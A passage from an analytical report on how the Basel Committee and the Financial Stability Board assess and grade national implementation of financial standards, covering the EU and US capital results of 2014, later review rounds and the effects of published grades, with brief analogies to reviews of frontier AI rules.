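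To deal with this, the Basel Committee has assessors decide the overall grade by removing all the deviations at once and comparing the bank's total risk-weighted assets before and after. This should also prevent double counting when the same weak definition appears under several components. The output floor's component grade covers only deviations in the floor's design, such as a percentage below 72.5%, because weaknesses in the general standardised methods already count in other components.

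Assessors don't extend this reasoning to the interaction between the two capital ratios. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and total exposures of 2,000. Its risk-based requirement of 7% comes to 70 of capital, and its leverage requirement of 3% comes to 60. If a weak national rule reduces its measured exposures to 1,900, the leverage requirement falls to 57, but the bank still needs 70. The team notes in its report which requirement binds, as background, but may not use this to excuse the deviation. That seems sensible, since the leverage ratio is meant as a backstop for when the risk weights are wrong.

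### Countries without final rules

Assessors have little to measure in a country that hasn't finished its rules. Before the 2025 handbook, this gave governments an incentive to publish no rules and wait for their assessment rather than publish weak ones and risk a poor grade.

The Basel Committee now lists a jurisdiction on its website as non-compliant, the lowest grade, by default if it has not published final rules for every applicable component by a set date. The date was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio, only weeks after the handbook came out, and it is 1 January 2028 for risk-weighted assets. A country with final rules for seven of the eight parts of the risk-weighted assets standard would still be graded non-compliant.

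The default grade should affect only a few countries. According to the Basel Committee, members have, with few exceptions, announced that banks must apply the revised standards by April 2027. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the US proposal contained no deadline for banks. The US agencies have until the start of 2028 to publish final rules.

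When a country publishes its missing rules, the Committee replaces the default grade with "to be determined" until the assessment is complete. It does this regardless of the rules' quality, so a government could temporarily escape the lowest grade by adopting a weak rule.

An overly long transition would count against the country later. Suppose its output floor is still only 65% on 1 January 2028, when the Basel standard requires the full 72.5%. A bank with a modelled total of 680 and a standardised total of 1,000 would report 680, while the standard would require 725. The team would assess how material that difference of 45 is as of 1 January 2028, and describe in the report how it will shrink as the transition ends.

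### The new name for the third grade

Until October 2025, the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) renamed it "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer.

The old name, "materially non-compliant", could easily sound worse than "non-compliant", the lowest grade, because "materially" usually emphasises that a breach is important. The Committee had known about this problem for years. Its 2018 handbook already called for press releases to say where each overall grade stood on the scale, for example "one notch above the lowest overall grade". The Committee kept this practice after the change, and Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) repeated that "largely compliant" was "one notch below the highest overall grade".

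An explanation like this helps people who read past the headline. But the old name also correctly conveyed that the deviations mattered. When the European Union received the grade for its capital rules, the trade press readily understood that it was bad news, and GlobalCapital titled its article *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*. The grade "partially non-compliant" would probably not have produced the same headline.

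The new name also makes the second and third grades harder to tell apart. In ordinary English, a largely compliant country is also partially non-compliant, since part of its rules falls short. Yet the Committee uses these names to separate a limited impact from a significant one, which is arguably the most important distinction on the scale.

The new name makes the order of the two lowest grades clearer, but it makes the third grade sound less serious. The Committee gave clarity as its only reason, and there is no need to assume that it wanted to spare anyone embarrassment. Still, it could have made the order clear by numbering the grades from one to four and keeping the word "materially".

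## The grades given since 2012, including those of the European Union and the United States

On 5 December 2014, the Basel Committee graded the European Union's bank capital rules materially non-compliant, the old name for the second-lowest of its four grades. The same day, it graded the United States' capital rules largely compliant, one grade higher. The EU was the first jurisdiction to fail overall, as the think tank Open Europe noted on its blog (2014), and it received the lowest grade for one component.

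### The two results side by side

The EU team assessed the regulation and directive that had applied since January 2014, and relevant national rules in the nine member states then on the Committee. The US team assessed the rules that American agencies published in July 2013.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant components | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
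| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Components graded | 14 | 13 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU figures come from the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) and the US figures from its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014). The United States has one fewer component because its agencies had chosen to adopt only the most advanced approach to operational risk.

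The Committee gave the United States a better overall grade than the EU because it judged the European deviations to matter more. The EU nevertheless had a slightly larger share of components in the top two grades, with 12 of 14 (86%) against 11 of 13 (85%) for the United States.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) justified the overall grade by stating that a jurisdiction is materially non-compliant if, for example, it has not satisfied key provisions. For the United States, the Committee cited its definition of largely compliant, under which a country misses only minor provisions and the differences have a limited impact. That definition is slightly awkward here, since two American components had just received a grade associated with missing key provisions. Presumably the Committee meant that those two components were minor relative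 to the whole capital framework, but its announcement did not say so.

Both results were also the highest allowed by the one-notch rule, which keeps the overall grade within one step of the worst component. The EU's worst component was non-compliant, so its overall grade could be no higher than materially non-compliant. The worst American components were materially non-compliant, which allowed an overall grade of largely compliant.

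The rule may not have existed in 2014, though. The Committee did not mention it when it announced the two grades, and the 2018 handbook, which included it, came four years later. According to the current edition of the Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments*, the previous edition applies to assessments conducted between 2012 and 2023. But the Committee approved that previous edition in 2022, so it can't have guided assessors in 2014. The grades could fit the rule by coincidence, or the Committee may have written down a practice assessors already followed.

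### The European exemption for derivatives

The EU's non-compliant component was its framework for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative doesn't pay. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Suppose a manufacturer with a floating-rate loan agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the floating rate. If interest rates fall, the manufacturer will owe the bank money over the remaining years of the contract.

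The bank loses money on this contract if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. It also loses if the manufacturer merely becomes more likely to go bankrupt, because the manufacturer's promise to pay is then worth less today. Banks account for this with a deduction called the credit valuation adjustment (CVA). In simplified form:

CVA = expected amount owed × probability of default × share lost in a default

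Suppose the bank expects the manufacturer to owe it 10 million, estimates a 5% probability of default, and would lose 60% of the amount owed in a default. The CVA is then 0.3 million. If the probability rises to 10%, the CVA doubles to 0.6 million, and the bank loses 0.3 million even though the manufacturer has never missed a payment.

Basel III makes banks hold capital against credit valuation adjustment (CVA) losses, which occur when a derivative loses value because the other party has become more likely to default. The EU waived that requirement for certain derivatives with non-financial companies and public-sector bodies, so a bank might hold no capital against the CVA loss on a contract with a manufacturer. In *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), Nicolas Véron, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the exemption's effect on capital ratios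 material. Open Europe wrote that the exemption "materially boosts bank capital ratios".

Neither of them quantified the boost. Véron added that the combined effect of the EU's departures from Basel III depended on each bank's risk profile. For example, a hypothetical bank with capital of 100 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000 reports a ratio of 10%. If the full CVA charge would add 50 to its risk-weighted assets, its ratio under the standard would be 9.5%. A savings bank that sells hardly any derivatives would report almost the same ratio with or without the full charge.

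### Loans to small firms and governments

The Basel Committee graded one component of the EU's rules materially non-compliant: the internal ratings-based approach, under which banks use their own estimates of default risk to calculate risk weights. It gave this grade mainly because of how the rules treated small and medium-sized enterprises, larger companies and governments.

For loans to SMEs, EU law multiplied the capital requirement by a "supporting factor". The European Commission acknowledged in its published reply, *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), that this offset the increase in capital that Basel III would otherwise have brought. If a bank had to hold €8 of capital against a loan before the reform and €10 after it, a factor of 0.8 would bring the requirement back to €8.

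For lending to governments, the issue was which method a bank could use. Basel lets a bank that adopts internal ratings keep some of its lending on the standardised method for a transitional period. EU law let banks keep certain exposures on that method permanently, and gave them more room than Basel did to assign a risk weight of zero to claims on governments and other public bodies. A bank with 200 in government bonds would add 20 to its risk-weighted assets if its own model put the weight at 10%, but adds nothing at a weight of zero.

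According to Véron, legislators changed these rules late in the process to make it easier for banks to finance governments and companies, which he called "mild financial repression with European characteristics". He had some sympathy with the zero risk weight for euro-area government debt, because the euro area lacked a lasting common fiscal framework. But the Committee's method still counts a rule as a deviation when there is a good reason for it.

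### The American failures

The United States received poor grades in two areas, securitisation and the standardised method for market risk. In securitisation, a bank pools loans such as mortgages and sells claims on the repayments. The standardised method uses a formula fixed by the regulator to set capital for possible losses on traded assets. Véron attributes both grades to the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on credit ratings in regulations.

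The EU had no such ban and received higher grades on the same two components. A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework* lists them among the four EU components graded largely compliant, along with the definition of capital and the standardised approach to credit risk.

The two jurisdictions had failed in different ways. Congress had banned the use of credit ratings throughout financial regulation, and the effect on Basel compliance was a by-product. European legislators had deliberately relaxed specific Basel requirements for specific borrowers. Assessors don't grade motives, but a foreign regulator judging whether a partner would keep its next promise would probably care about the difference.

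### From the preliminary grades to the final ones

The Committee had published preliminary reports on both jurisdictions in October 2012, when their rules were still drafts. It graded the EU's definition of capital as materially non-compliant then and largely compliant two years later.

Véron found the 2014 grade milder than expected, given that the main departures remained. EU rules were still generous about how banks count the insurance companies they own, which mattered most to large French groups, and about the capital of cooperative banks, which mattered in Germany among other places. They also contained temporary accounting exceptions for losses on government debt. EU negotiators had agreed a package of such departures, known as the "Danish compromise", in the first half of 2012, when Denmark held the Council presidency. Véron concluded that the negotiators had since persuaded the assessors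 to lower their estimate of the impact.

The assessors may well have been right about the impact. They had better reason to trust figures for final rules than for drafts, and an authority is allowed to comment so that it can correct mistakes. But the same change would appear if the authority had kept objecting until the assessors gave in, and readers can't tell from the grade alone which happened.

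The composition of the teams gives some reassurance about the process. Mark Zelmer, Canada's deputy superintendent of financial institutions, led the EU assessment, and Mark Branson, who ran the Swiss financial regulator, led the American one. Five of the seven other members of Branson's team came from the European Commission or from authorities in EU countries. The EU was itself under review at the time, and the two sides had argued for years about who was complying with the Basel standards. The United States received the better overall grade, which makes it unlikely that the Europeans used the review to retaliate.

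### The European reply

Michel Barnier, the commissioner who in 2011 had accused Washington of moving too slowly, reacted furiously to the preliminary report in 2012, according to Véron. The tone had changed by December 2014, when the European Commission called the programme "a welcome contribution" and noted that 12 of the EU's 14 components were compliant or largely compliant. It then defended the EU's rules on several grounds.

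The Commission first argued that the law needed some adaptations because it covered so many different banks. The EU applied a single rulebook, written with large international banks in mind, to all of its roughly 8,000 banks. These held about €45 trillion in assets, which the Commission put at 52% of the world total.

This doesn't explain why the adaptations had to cover the largest banks. Véron observed that the EU could have restricted the lenient provisions to small and medium-sized banks without any loss of compliance. He suspected that the preference for one rulebook was partly due to the large banks' influence.

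The Commission's argument about safety was stronger. All 20 banks in the assessors' sample had capital far above the required minimums, even after correction for the differences from Basel. The Commission added that supervisors often demanded more capital than the law required, which the assessment did not take into account. If these figures are right, the deviations had not left any of the 20 banks short of capital. They still made it harder to compare those banks with foreign ones, and comparability is one of the programme's two aims.

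On the CVA exemption, the Commission noted that the Basel Committee had decided in September 2014 to make major changes to its own CVA requirements. This is a reasonable argument against reading the grade harshly, though the existing standard was still the agreed one in December 2014. On lending to governments, the Commission expected guidelines by 2018 to limit the permanent exemptions. It also said that some of the alleged deviations were open to interpretation and that some methods of quantifying them might exaggerate their severity.

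The European Parliament was much less polite. In a joint statement, the leaders of its main political groups called the Basel Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency". They insisted that it could not modify decisions that European institutions had taken democratically, a power the Committee had never claimed. Véron also pointed out that the world's main economies, including the EU and its largest member states, had repeatedly endorsed Basel III at G20 summits, and that Eurosceptics make much the same complaint about the EU itself.

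The American agencies also contested some conclusions, while praising the team's work.

### Véron's criticism

Véron thought the process was rigorous and the grade deserved, and he directed his criticism at the EU. He complained, among other things, that investors did not know how much lower European capital ratios would be under the full standard. In October 2014, European authorities had published the results of an examination of the euro area's 130 biggest banks, including a capital ratio that the press widely described as "fully-loaded Basel III". That ratio was calculated under EU law and included the EU's exemptions. The European Banking Authority had labelled it correctly, but many readers had evidently mistaken it for the Basel ratio.

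Véron also argued that the EU was damaging its own position. He quoted a senior policymaker's phrase, "compliance is influence", meaning that a jurisdiction that follows agreed standards has more say in the next ones. And if the EU could plead special circumstances, other members could cite that as a precedent for their own exceptions.

His title called the EU "the global laggard", which went further than the grades strictly supported at the time, since the Committee had not yet assessed about half of its members. Véron defended it on the grounds that the finished reports already covered the home jurisdictions of all 30 banks that the Financial Stability Board classed as globally systemically important, including fourteen in the EU and eight in the United States. A worse grade for a smaller banking system would not have changed his conclusion.

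The seven other jurisdictions with finished reports (Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada) had all received the top grade, compliant. A jurisdiction could receive it without being fully compliant on every component, as Switzerland did in 2013 with 11 compliant components and three largely compliant ones, according to CMS's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013).

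### Liquidity, stable funding and large exposures

The Committee went on to assess other parts of Basel III, one or two standards at a time. It also reviewed the rules on systemically important banks in five jurisdictions in June 2016. The main rounds look like this, using the Basel Committee's list of reports:

| Standard | Round | Jurisdictions with a report | EU report | US report | UK report |
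|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | 2012–16 | 19 | December 2014 | December 2014 | Part of the EU |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 2014–17 | 19 | July 2017 | July 2017 | Part of the EU |
| Net stable funding ratio | 2018–25 | 19 | July 2022 | July 2023 | December 2025 |
| Large exposures | 2018–25 | 19 | July 2022 | July 2023 | December 2025 |
| Leverage ratio | 2025 onwards | 6 so far | Due mid-2027 | Due mid-2027 | October 2026 |

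The number stays at 19 from 2018 because the United Kingdom, no longer in the EU, joined the list as Russia dropped off it.

The Basel Committee graded the United Kingdom largely compliant on both the net stable funding and large exposures standards, Crowdfund Insider reported. Canada received the higher grade of compliant on both in July 2019, and its rules exceeded the standards in some areas, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication.

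Korea's results were mixed. It was largely compliant on capital in 2016 and compliant on the liquidity coverage ratio. In 2024 it was compliant on net stable funding and largely compliant on large exposures. These grades appear in 박 (2026), in *한국 은행들 국제기준 완벽히 맞췄다*, a Korean newspaper article about the latest round. (The headline means "Korean banks have met the international standard perfectly".)

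### The leverage ratio reports of October 2026

One team assessed the leverage ratio rules of Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Its leader came from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and its four other members from the central banks of Brazil, India, Spain and Sweden.

Korea received the top grade overall and for the definition of the ratio, the measurement of exposures and disclosure, although its rules deviated from Basel's on one type of letter of credit. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller on a customer's behalf, and only part of the promised amount counts as exposure. For this type, Korean rules counted 20%, while Basel requires 50%.

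Suppose a Korean bank has capital of 50 and exposures of 1,000, including 2 for letters of credit worth 10. Under Basel those letters would count for 5, so total exposures would be 1,003 and the bank's ratio would fall from 5% to 4.99%. The assessors considered the actual effect immaterial and did not lower the grade. On a literal reading of the definitions in force before 2025, Korea could have lost the top grade because of this difference.

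박 reported that Korea's regulator also amended its detailed rules during the assessment where it thought this necessary. Korea's result therefore describes the amended rules.

Canada and the United Kingdom seem to have received lower grades than Korea, which got the highest possible grade. *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean edition of HuffPost, ranks Korea above both in its headline but does not give their grades. If the headline is right, they were most likely graded largely compliant. The article doesn't mention the results for Australia, Japan and Switzerland. These three may have matched Korea, but this is only suggested by the headline's choice of the other two countries.

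### Counting the grades

The main rounds have produced 82 overall grades, 19 in each of four rounds and six for the leverage ratio. The Committee's list of reports gives dates without grades, so the full record is hard to see. The table below covers 18 of the 82 grades. It includes every jurisdiction with a final capital grade by the end of 2014, plus later grades for Canada, Korea and the United Kingdom.

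| Standard | Compliant | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland | Korea, United States | European Union |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Korea | | |
| Net stable funding ratio | Canada, Korea | United Kingdom | |
| Large exposures | Canada | Korea, United Kingdom | |
| Leverage ratio | Korea | | |
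| Total | 12 | 5 | 1 |

Seventeen of the 18 grades are good, and no overall grade is non-compliant. The 18 are not a random sample, so the percentage may not hold for the other 64.

Component grades vary more than overall grades. In the capital round, the EU, the United States and Switzerland received 41 component grades between them: 26 compliant, 11 largely compliant, three materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. Three of the 15 grades below compliant went to a country whose overall grade was compliant.

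Many good grades can be expected even without lenient grading. Each member has already accepted the standard, which sets only minimums, and can amend its rules before the cut-off date. In its 2014 announcements, the Basel Committee said that many of the jurisdictions assessed had already amended their regulations in response to findings. A final grade is therefore a poor measure of how far the rules were from the standard when the review began.

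Lenient assessors would produce the same pattern, so counting grades can't show which explanation is right. The EU's result is some evidence against general leniency. Nine of the Committee's 27 member countries belonged to the EU at the time, which gave assessors an obvious reason to be lenient, but they gave it the lowest grade for one component and published the result. This shows that a bad grade was possible, which makes the good grades elsewhere more believable. However, assessors may not have been equally strict with everyone, and one low grade from 2014 is weak evidence about reviews in 2026.

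### The timetable to 2030

The Basel Committee plans to publish the remaining reports of the current rounds as follows:

| Expected publication | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Switzerland, United Kingdom (published in October) | Hong Kong |
| Second quarter of 2027 | China, European Union, Indonesia, United States | |
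| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Argentina, Brazil, India, South Africa, Türkiye | Japan, Korea, Singapore |
| Second quarter of 2028 | Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore | Saudi Arabia |
| Fourth quarter of 2028 | | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, United Kingdom |
| Second quarter of 2029 | | European Union, Switzerland, United States |
| Fourth quarter of 2029 | | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
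| Second quarter of 2030 | | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye |

Hong Kong's report will be the first on the revised calculation of risk-weighted assets. It was not on the Committee's list in mid-November 2026, but it is not due until the end of December.

The EU's next grade on risk-weighted assets is due more than 14 years after its last one. For Brazil, China and Switzerland, the gap will be about 16 years. The Committee lists only two formal follow-up assessments in between, of Japan's capital rules in 2016 and Mexico's liquidity rules in 2023. Investors in European banks have therefore had no new peer grade of the EU's capital rules since 2014, regardless of what legislators have changed. Banking rules change slowly enough that an old grade keeps some value. Rules for frontier AI would need much more frequent reviews, because the models they cover can change completely within a year or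 two.

Russia is not in this timetable. The last reports on Russia, which cover capital and the liquidity coverage ratio, date from March 2016. The Basel Committee states that it has reviewed "all members' implementation" of the net stable funding and large exposures standards, but the entries for Russia are blank. The Committee's separate monitoring of adoption has not been updated for Russia since September 2021, and its summary omits the country.

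These gaps are understandable, because Russia has been suspended from meetings and an assessment requires both sides to cooperate. The Committee has left them unfilled. As a result, other governments know least about the rules of the member with which they have the worst relations. A review of national AI rules would have the same weakness if relations between the main AI powers broke down.

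## How the Financial Stability Board's thematic reviews compare members

A Basel assessment tests national rules against one standard, while a thematic review by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) examines one subject across all the Board's members. The FSB doesn't always grade members. In 2024 and 2025, it reviewed their progress on money market funds and crypto-assets, but in October 2026 it graded them on their plans for funding the rescue of a failing bank's vital functions.

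### One subject, all members

The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017) sets out the procedure for thematic reviews. The FSB's standing committee on standards implementation expects to run one or two a year. It gives priority to the reforms that matter most for global stability and to areas where earlier monitoring has found gaps. A small team of experts from national authorities and international bodies collects information, partly through questionnaires, discusses it with the authorities and drafts a report. The committee debates the draft before publication and then monitors whether members do what they agreed to do.

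The FSB also reviews individual countries, about three a year, so a full cycle takes around eight years. A country review usually follows up on recommendations from the IMF and the World Bank. According to the FSB's *Peer Review Reports*, recent reviews of Spain and the Netherlands examined how well their financial sectors could withstand cyberattacks and recommended further steps. Spain volunteered for its review, according to Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience*. A country review does not comprehensively assess a member's compliance with international standards, so it can't replace a Basel assessment.

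| | Basel assessment | Thematic review | Country review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One or several jurisdictions | In principle, all FSB members | One member |
| Compared with | The text of a Basel standard | A standard or policy, if one exists | Mainly earlier IMF and World Bank recommendations |
| Looks beyond written rules | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Usual duration | About 12 months | 7–12 months | 7–12 months |

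The FSB leaves a subject to another body if that body alone is responsible for it and runs a comparable peer review. This is why the Basel Committee reviews bank capital rules itself.

Under the handbook, reviewers should evaluate members' adherence to international standards, and criteria should be developed where none exist. But the handbook's objectives and principles don't mention grades, so a review could be a simple stocktake on one subject and a graded assessment on another. Outside its peer reviews, the FSB also publishes the status of reforms. For instance, its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has an annex on implementation by member jurisdiction.

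### Money market funds

A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Investors can withdraw at short notice, but the fund may be unable to sell some of its assets quickly. This liquidity mismatch can lead to a run.

Suppose a fund has 100 shares and its assets fall from 100 to 95. If it still pays 1 per share and investors redeem 20 shares, 75 remains for the other 80 shares, or about 0.94 each. Every investor therefore has a reason to redeem before the others. If the fund instead values its assets at current market prices and pays 0.95, the remaining shares are also worth 0.95. That removes one reason to redeem early, but investors may still rush to redeem if they think the fund will soon run out of assets it can sell easily.

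The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the standard-setter for securities regulators, issued recommendations on these funds in 2012. By September 2024, all FSB members had adopted its fair-value approach to valuing assets, according to an official report quoted by Crane Data, a money fund news publisher. Adoption of the 2012 recommendations was already well advanced in the largest markets by March 2020, but it was not enough to keep these funds from being among the weak points that led governments and central banks to intervene when markets seized up that month.

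The FSB made further proposals in 2021, and its 2024 thematic review took stock of the measures that members had adopted or planned in response. The review did not assess whether these measures reduced the risk to financial stability. The FSB left that assessment to separate work in 2026.

This test is much looser than a Basel assessment, which does not count planned rules. The FSB usually writes high-level recommendations so that members can adapt them to their own markets. This also makes it harder to say what a faithful national version would look like. For example, a member might require funds to hold more assets that are easy to sell but set the minimum too low to stop a run. A stocktake would record the new requirement, and only a closer study would show the weakness.

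The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report on fifteen years of monitoring, still listed liquidity mismatch in money market funds among the main gaps in implementation. A stocktake can support that kind of conclusion. IOSCO's 2020 consistency review came closer to testing transposition, since it examined national rules on valuation, liquidity and stable share prices. It covered only the nine largest markets for these funds, but a weak rule could do the most damage there.

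### Crypto-assets

In 2023 the FSB finished a framework for regulating crypto-assets, with recommendations on trading and related services and on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value. Two years later it reviewed how far jurisdictions had put the framework into effect, sending them a questionnaire and inviting comments from outsiders. According to A&O Shearman, the review covered regulatory frameworks, data reporting, cross-border cooperation and stablecoins.

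The results came out on 16 October 2025. Payment Expert's *FSB warns 'global' crypto oversight is still local* (2025) gives these figures for frameworks that address risks to financial stability:

| Stage | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final framework in place | 11 | 39% |
| Consulting on a framework or finalising it | 8 | 29% |
| Partial framework | 3 | 11% |
| Early stage | 6 | 21% |

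These figures add up to 28 jurisdictions, while CoinGeek reported that the review covered 37, including some that are not FSB members. The other nine don't necessarily belong in the bottom row, because the review may have left them out of this count for a good reason. But if none of the nine had a final framework, the share of jurisdictions with one would fall from 39% to 30%.

The categories show how far each jurisdiction had got in making rules, so they resemble the Basel Committee's monitoring of timeliness more than its graded assessments. Suppose two countries have finished their stablecoin rules. One makes issuers hold safe assets equal in value to all the tokens they have sold, and the other lets them hold risky assets. Both countries could appear in the top category. An investor or foreign regulator would have to read the rules to find out which country had followed the recommendations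 more closely.

The review also found that regulators were relying on cooperation agreements designed for older kinds of market, according to Payment Expert. Two countries can each have complete rules on paper and still fail to supervise a crypto firm that operates in both, because neither regulator can get the information it needs from the other. A line-by-line comparison of rules would probably have missed this problem, because finding it requires looking at several jurisdictions together.

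### The review that gave grades

The FSB's next thematic review covered public backstops for failing banks. When a very large bank fails, the authorities try to keep its essential services running while they sell or wind up the rest. This process, called resolution, can require a lot of cash at short notice. A public backstop provides that cash temporarily and only as a last resort.

The FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) examined how members designed their backstops and how they limited both losses to taxpayers and moral hazard, here the risk that banks behave recklessly because they expect public help. The terms of reference provided for a report on members' progress and their alignment with the FSB's existing standard and its 2016 guidance. Their description of the report did not mention grades.

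The Financial Stability Board (FSB) graded jurisdictions on bank crisis resolution in its report of 9 October 2026. Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获"重大不合规"评级* (2026) reported that only the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong, out of 19 jurisdictions, fully met the standard. Its headline said that several were rated "materially non-compliant". Mainland China received that grade overall and for two components, the credibility of its funding arrangements and its safeguards against moral hazard, but was rated largely compliant on recovering public losses. The line above *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), a Risk.net interview with the FSB's secretary general, listed the EU alongside China among the jurisdictions with a "failing grade".

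These grades are of the same kind as the Basel Committee's and use the name that the Committee had dropped a year earlier, but jurisdictions scored much lower. Four of 19 fully met the backstop standard, while seven of the nine with final Basel capital grades at the end of 2014 had received the top grade.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the reviewers looked at. According to Caixin, the FSB noted that China's deposit insurance fund and financial stability fund were both below their target sizes. The central bank's arrangement for lending to the deposit insurance fund was also not yet ready for use. A Basel assessment would not normally check these things. If a law creates a rescue fund of 100 and the fund contains 30, an assessor who reads only the law will miss the shortfall.

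The FSB had publicly singled out jurisdictions before, though not in a thematic review of its members. In 2010 it began to evaluate whether countries met international standards on cooperation and information exchange between regulators, and in November 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela, neither of them FSB members, as non-cooperative. Criticising a non-member is easier, so China's poor grade in 2026 is stronger evidence than the 2011 listing that peers are willing to judge one another.

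### The Quarles review

By then the FSB was also well into the review of its own monitoring that South Africa had requested, amid worries that governments were losing interest in finishing the reforms. The FSB appointed Randal Quarles to lead the review and called him an independent external chair (FSB, 2025). He was independent in the sense that he no longer held office, but he had previously chaired the FSB and been the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

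Four senior officials from the FSB's own decision-making body supported Quarles. One was Mark Branson, who had led the Basel assessment of the United States in 2014 and now ran Germany's financial regulator. Another was Ryozo Himino, deputy governor of the Bank of Japan and chair of the committee that oversees the peer reviews. They knew the system well, and some were reviewing work they were partly responsible for.

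The October 2025 interim report was based on existing implementation reports, not new monitoring. It concluded that members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation", despite an active monitoring programme. Quarles wrote of a "concerning trend" of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years.

Members' progress varied by subject. Reforms to derivatives markets were largely complete. Plans for dealing with failing banks still had gaps, including incomplete arrangements for funding a resolution, which the FSB graded its members on a year later. Members had generally gone furthest in carrying out recommendations agreed soon after the 2008 crisis. The report suggested that memory of the crisis had motivated them and that the pandemic had later diverted regulators' attention, but it left a proper examination of the causes to the second phase.

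For the latest Basel reforms, it measured adoption both as a share of members and as a share of banking assets, a method that would improve any count of jurisdictions. In a group of ten members, nine might each hold 5% of total banking assets and the tenth 55%. If only the tenth has failed to adopt a rule, 90% of members have adopted it, but they hold only 45% of the assets. The crypto figures weight every jurisdiction equally, so they don't show whether the largest markets were among the 11 that had finished.

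The monitoring had not produced full implementation, but we can't infer from this whether grades work better than stocktakes. Basel III was among the unfinished reforms despite its graded assessments, though the Basel Committee had not yet introduced its default grade for members without final rules.

The second phase was meant to assess the FSB's monitoring tools and recommend improvements. Its report came out in October 2026, as the Bank of Japan announced in *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026).

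### What a grade adds, and what it costs

The most obvious advantage of grades is that people notice them. Caixin's headline named others that failed alongside China, and its story gave China's own grade near the top. Risk.net cited the failing grades when introducing its interview, and Payment Expert opened its crypto story with the number of jurisdictions at each stage. A finance minister can more easily ignore being one of six unnamed laggards than a poor grade given to the country by name. But the embarrassment may not lead anyone to change a rule.

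A grade may also make officials less candid. The FSB lists the exchange of information and lessons among the main benefits of peer review, and officials are more likely to admit that an arrangement doesn't work if the admission won't lower their grade. Grading gives an authority more reason to describe an unfinished rescue fund as nearly ready, but it also gives reviewers more reason to check. The backstop results suggest that this problem is manageable, since either the reviewers recognised overly favourable answers or the authorities answered honestly anyway.

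Thematic reviews make members easier to compare, whether or not they give grades, because one team asks every member the same questions at about the same time. In the current Basel round on risk-weighted assets, different teams will write the reports over more than three years, and a rule could change several times between the first report and the last.

Thematic reviews also take less time per member. A single team can cover the whole membership in a year or less, about as long as a Basel team for risk-weighted assets needs for one jurisdiction. A team can cover 24 countries and territories that quickly only because it doesn't go through every national rulebook line by line and relies more on what the authorities tell it. Adding grades to a thematic review doesn't make this evidence any stronger, and a grade based on a questionnaire could easily look more exact than it is.

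Grading also requires a standard. The FSB could grade backstops because it had a standard from 2011 and detailed guidance from 2016. Its handbook also allows thematic reviews of subjects that have no international standard yet, and these reviews can recommend that one be written. Governments could use this kind of review for frontier AI now, by asking every participating country what its law requires of developers and publishing the answers side by side. The review would show where national rules differ, and governments could repeat it every year as the models change. It could not show which countries were complying with an agreement until they had agreed on a text.

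## Whether a poor grade changes national rules

Reviews under the RCAP have led regulators to correct many hundreds of provisions, mostly before the Basel Committee published a grade. Published grades have a much weaker record of changing rules. The European Union received a poor grade in 2014 but kept the two most prominent deviations behind it, and later extended one of them.

A regulator might correct its rules during an assessment to get a better grade. A government might change them afterwards because the published grade embarrasses it or makes investors wary of its banks. It might also avoid writing a weak rule in the first place because it expects assessors to notice. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

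### Corrections before the cut-off date

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), a report to the G20 leaders, counts more than 1,200 deviations in the capital round and more than 200 in the round on the liquidity coverage ratio. The capital round covered 19 jurisdictions, so the average was more than 60 deviations per jurisdiction. Members corrected most of the capital deviations and "the vast majority" of the liquidity ones during the assessments.

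The Committee doesn't sort these totals by importance, so they could be mostly trivial fixes. The 2013 assessment of China is more informative because the Committee published a 22-page list of the corrections. The China Banking Regulatory Commission, then the country's bank regulator, fixed about 90 issues in four notices dated 19 July 2013, the assessment's cut-off date.

Many of the entries supply missing detail. For example, China already let banks make their own estimates of how far collateral might fall in value, subject to the regulator's approval, but its rules didn't list Basel's conditions for doing so until a notice added them. Another entry deals with a type of credit protection contract that, according to the regulator, did not exist in China.

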